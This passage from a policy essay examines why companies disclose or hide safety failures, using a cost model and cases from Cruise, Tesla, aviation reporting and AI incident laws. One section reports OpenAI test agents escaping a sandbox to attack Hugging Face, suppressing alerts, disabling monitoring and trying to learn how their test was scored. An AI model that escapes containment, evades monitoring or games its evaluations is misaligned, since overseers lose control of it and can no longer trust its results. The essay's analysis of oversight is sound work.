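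In this model, each company acts as a single, calculating decision-maker. In a real company, the person who decides whether to disclose an accident may lose her job over it, and may have moved on by the time anyone discovers a cover-up. She may also misjudge q badly. These are reasons to doubt the model's exact thresholds, though most of them make hiding more likely than the model predicts.

### A smaller penalty for owning up

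Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the law sets the penalties. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model, in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. Self-reporting has two advantages in this model. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

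One way to encourage disclosure is to charge developers who report a failure about what they would pay on average if they hid it. In the example where betrayal led the company to hide its failures, disclosure cost $14 million and hiding cost $13.5 million. A discount of slightly more than $0.5 million for prompt disclosure would lead the company to report the failure. It would still pay almost $13.5 million, so it would have nearly as much reason to be careful as before.

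But a regulator can discount only the part of D that it controls. Suppose that D is $14 million, of which $2 million is a fine, and C is only $10 million. Hiding costs an expected $7.2 million, so the company needs a discount of $6.8 million, and cancelling the whole fine provides less than a third of it. The rest of D comes from lawsuits and lost customers, which the regulator cannot waive. A leniency scheme therefore does less to encourage disclosure when more of the cost of a failure comes from public anger.

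Some evidence suggests that companies overestimate the legal risk of disclosing failures. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and that lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling anyway. Hospitals also usually disclose an error privately to one patient, which is rather different from announcing that a whole fleet has a fault.

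### The price of knowing

A company that suspects a fault can also avoid choosing between disclosing and hiding it by not investigating. If outsiders later discover the fault, the company pays D but not C, because it hid nothing. With D at $10 million, C at $20 million and q at 0.3, its expected cost is $3 million. If it investigates and finds the fault, it pays $10 million by disclosing it or an expected $9 million by hiding it. Finding the fault therefore raises the company's expected cost by at least $6 million.

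Investigating a fault also has a benefit, because a company that understands the fault can fix it before it hurts anyone else. In this example, the company gains financially only if that benefit is worth more than $6 million plus the cost of the investigation. A taxi company whose cars will encounter the same situation every week will probably investigate. The incentive is weaker for a developer that suspects a rare fault in a model it plans to replace in six months.

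Courts may also impose larger damages on companies that studied a risk beforehand. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life, writes that the award arose partly because the company had analysed the risk of burns and the cost of changing the design. One of its engineers had estimated in 1973 that deaths in fuel-fed fires cost GM about $2.40 per car. The trial judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

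In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether the analysis itself provokes jurors by giving almost 500 jury-eligible citizens car accident cases that differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. As in the mock-jury research that Marchant and Bazzi drew on, jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, and punished them more for using a higher value of life. Viscusi also found that even a sound analysis did not protect the company.

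Anger alone would not explain why a higher value of life led to larger awards against the company. Viscusi thinks the number acted as an anchor, so that jurors started from a large figure and adjusted it to reach a suitable punishment. His follow-up in *Punitive Damages* found that the size of awards depended on how the parties presented the economic analysis at trial.

The psychologist MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that nobody should be surprised, given the Ford Pinto scandal. The public had heard that Ford rejected an $11 safety change to each car because of a cost-benefit analysis. (The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that this story is largely a myth, because Ford prepared the analysis for a regulator and it concerned rollover fires in American cars generally.) Jurors who remember the Pinto may take any cost-benefit analysis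 as a sign that the company knew of the danger and chose money over safety.

Jurors may also be punishing companies for rejecting a safety measure rather than for analysing the risk, since every company in these cases had rejected one and someone was hurt. A company that did the same analysis and then bought the measure might never have been taken to court. The safest policy is therefore to analyse risks and fix what the analysis finds, but when a fix costs far more than it is worth, the experiments give a company a reason not to write anything down.

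Real cases could be better or worse for companies than the experiments suggest. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk, so judges may correct some awards. But surveys of individual jurors may understate what a jury would award. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book on about twenty such experiments, reports that awards became both larger and more erratic when jurors deliberated together.

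A safety test is an AI developer's equivalent of a risk analysis. A developer that tests for a dangerous capability, finds it and releases the model anyway has created a document that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it in front of a jury. Much of the advantage of not testing would disappear if a company that failed to look for an obvious fault had to pay the same C as one that hid it.

### Cruise and the missing part of the crash

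On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Local News Matters (2024), it did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise filed the crash report NHTSA requires but left out the second movement and the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, while Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that staff who knew about the dragging did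 not mention it.

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | loss of its permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and a plan to improve its reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

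NHTSA's penalty was part of a consent order. Cruise had also recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash to update their software (Chapman, 2024). According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise was criminally charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Cruise admitted this under a deferred prosecution agreement that runs for three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

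The financial penalties add up to about $2.1 million. If they had been all of C, and q had been 0.3, hiding would have paid whenever disclosure cost more than about $0.9 million, which is very little for a company with hundreds of cars. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. But California said it took them away both because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented their safety, so nobody can say how much of that loss belongs to D and how much to C.

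General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and its aftermath probably contributed, since they had kept Cruise's taxis out of service for more than a year, but the closure is an imperfect measure of how much dishonesty hurts a developer.

Cruise also fits the model poorly in one respect, because the dragging was almost certain to become known. The woman survived, emergency crews had freed her from under the car, and the car's cameras had recorded everything. A company weighing only its own interests would have described the dragging in the first phone call. Cruise's lawyers found that its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. The true account was much more favorable than most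 companies in Cruise's position could expect, since it began with a human driver who had fled. Cruise left out the dragging, the one part of the event that a human driver would have been less likely to cause.

### Tesla and the crash data

In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

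The car had recorded data and video around the time of the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing the recording, and an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. According to the recovered files, the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had honestly believed it did not have the data.

If the plaintiffs were right, the case shows how q can rise years after the event, when somebody with the right skills examines a chip. If Tesla was right, the case is an example of poor record-keeping, which can have the same result as deliberate concealment. The $200 million in punitive damages doesn't show which side was right, because the jury had also heard that Tesla oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and the verdict did not divide the sum among these complaints.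 Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

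| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI disclosed that another model had escaped a test environment and posted to the website GitHub |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 4 August | attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a report on the attack |
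| 30 September | California served OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sued |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI told California's investigators that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General and other signatories (2026) complained that the test environment had not been secure. Later that month, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

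The announcement of 21 July was therefore prompt once OpenAI knew, but it is little evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it could hide a failure. Hugging Face had the attackers' traces on its own servers and had already told the public, so q was close to 1 and even a company with no scruples would have disclosed.

Failures without an outside victim are a better test of whether developers hide failures. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. This gap alone doesn't show that OpenAI hid the other incidents, since it told the state about them and some may have been trivial. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California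 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas amounted to "a smattering of publicly available information".

OpenAI rejects this account. A spokesman said that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the dispute. Some of the state's material came from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cited the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its November research on how hard capable models are to supervise (Boone, 2026). Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, even if OpenAI loses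 because of what it did not publish.

California is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. As with Cruise, the orders matter more than the fines. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation.

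### The cover-ups that nobody hears about

These cases cannot show how often concealment succeeds, because they include only cover-ups that were discovered. Suppose ten companies have been caught hiding failures. If the chance of getting caught is 30%, about 23 others got away with it, but if the chance is 5%, about 190 did.

A company's clean record is also hard to interpret. KQED pointed out in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. The others may have better containment, run fewer tests, fail to notice escapes or choose not to disclose them. Ranking developers by the number of failures they disclose would reward those that keep failures secret.

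Auditors could estimate a company's reporting rate by checking its logs for randomly chosen days. If they checked a hundred days and found 40 incidents that the company should have reported, of which it had reported 30, its reporting rate would be about 75%. The estimate would miss anything that never reached the logs, but it would be much better than counting scandals.

### Protected reporting in aviation

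Aviation reduces D almost to zero for small failures. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was designed to pass on such warnings. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which doesn't investigate anyone and removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, agrees not to fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

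The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people do report when they have little to lose. It is harder to tell whether the system has made flying safer, because accident rates have fallen a great deal since 1976, but radar, cockpit warning systems and training have also improved.

The protection also suits AI developers less well than it suits pilots. It covers individuals, whereas companies make the important decisions about AI failures. A pilot is aboard the aircraft, so has a strong reason to want the hazard fixed. A near miss has no victim, so few members of the public get angry about it. Many of the escapes from test environments also had no victim, and a confidential scheme looks most promising for those incidents. Such a scheme would probably have done little for Cruise, because a pedestrian had already been hurt.

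### Rules that require a report

A reporting duty works differently. It turns silence into an offence, which raises C, and it gives officials records to check, which raises q.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, from June 2025 | serious crashes of automated vehicles | 5 days | NHTSA |
| California's SB 53 | critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | state emergency services office |
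| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | safety incidents | 72 hours | state |
| EU AI Act, under its code of practice | serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The American crash-reporting order, which NHTSA issued in 2021, has the longest record. It at first required a report within one day of a serious crash. The 2025 version allows five days, exempts crashes of automated cars that cause less than $1,000 of damage, and no longer requires reports of crashes with driver-assistance systems if the only consequence was a towed vehicle. The longer deadline should do little harm and may make reports more accurate. Dropping whole categories of crash does more harm, because minor crashes are common enough to reveal a pattern before somebody dies.

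NHTSA's reporting order has been useful in two ways. The insurers' researchers who compared Waymo with human drivers used data collected under it, and it allowed federal authorities to punish Cruise for filing a false report. Without a duty to report, Cruise could have chosen how much of the crash to describe. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their crash descriptions as confidential business information, and Tesla has routinely done so, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

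California's AI law, SB 53, did not cover the most prominent AI incident of its first year. The law took effect in January 2026, and KQED reports that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. It defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A roughly equivalent aviation rule would require airlines to report only crashes. The 15-day reporting deadline would also have been of little use, since the attack lasted less than three days. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had to sue under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

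The model does support one feature of SB 53. Reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests, and the state publishes only an anonymised summary. A company can therefore inform officials without facing the full force of public anger, which lowers D. But the public has to trust those officials to act.

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which might well have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face. There is no evidence yet on how well either rule works. The penalties look small. At a q of 0.3, a C of $1 million would deter a cover-up only if disclosure cost less than about $430,000. These reporting duties will work mainly if breaking them has worse consequences than the fine, as it did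 for Cruise.

### Employees, auditors and investigators

Whistleblowers raise the chance that a hidden failure is exposed. By the time Cruise's staff met with regulators, more than a hundred employees knew that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. If each of 100 people independently had a 1% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large. NHTSA can pay similar rewards, and in 2021 it gave more than $24 million to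 a former Hyundai engineer who had reported safety defects.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it does not reward them for reporting. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against retaliation mainly covers staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a hidden failure may not be covered.

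Rewards for employees can also conflict with leniency for companies. The economists Angelucci and Han point out that schemes for corporate self-reporting often shield the employees involved too, while schemes for employees are rare and don't systematically address the company's penalty. Managers would have a reason to keep staff from learning about failures if an employee's report always cost the company the full D + C, but they would have less reason to prevent failures if it cost the company nothing.

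Leniency for companies seems to work best when they expect to be caught. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to use this scheme if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them. This fits the model, in which even a generous discount leaves hiding cheaper at a q of 5%.

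Independent investigators can find problems that a company would not have looked for. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents but cannot fine anyone, and the law bars lawyers from using its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information from it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. It also criticised the company's safety culture in detail.

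AI has no such board, but the evaluation organisation METR did investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had said that its models went looking for the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Developers need to know the motive to prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers would not stop a model from trying to learn how the test is scored.

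But METR could not have forced OpenAI to cooperate. A board with legal powers could, but it would still depend on what the developer had recorded. It would help the board if developers had to keep agents' logs for several years and a third party held a copy. Such a rule would also have settled a dispute like the one over Tesla's data. This would be expensive for a company that runs millions of agents, and the logs would contain users' private information, so the rule would probably have to be limited to tests of the most capable models.
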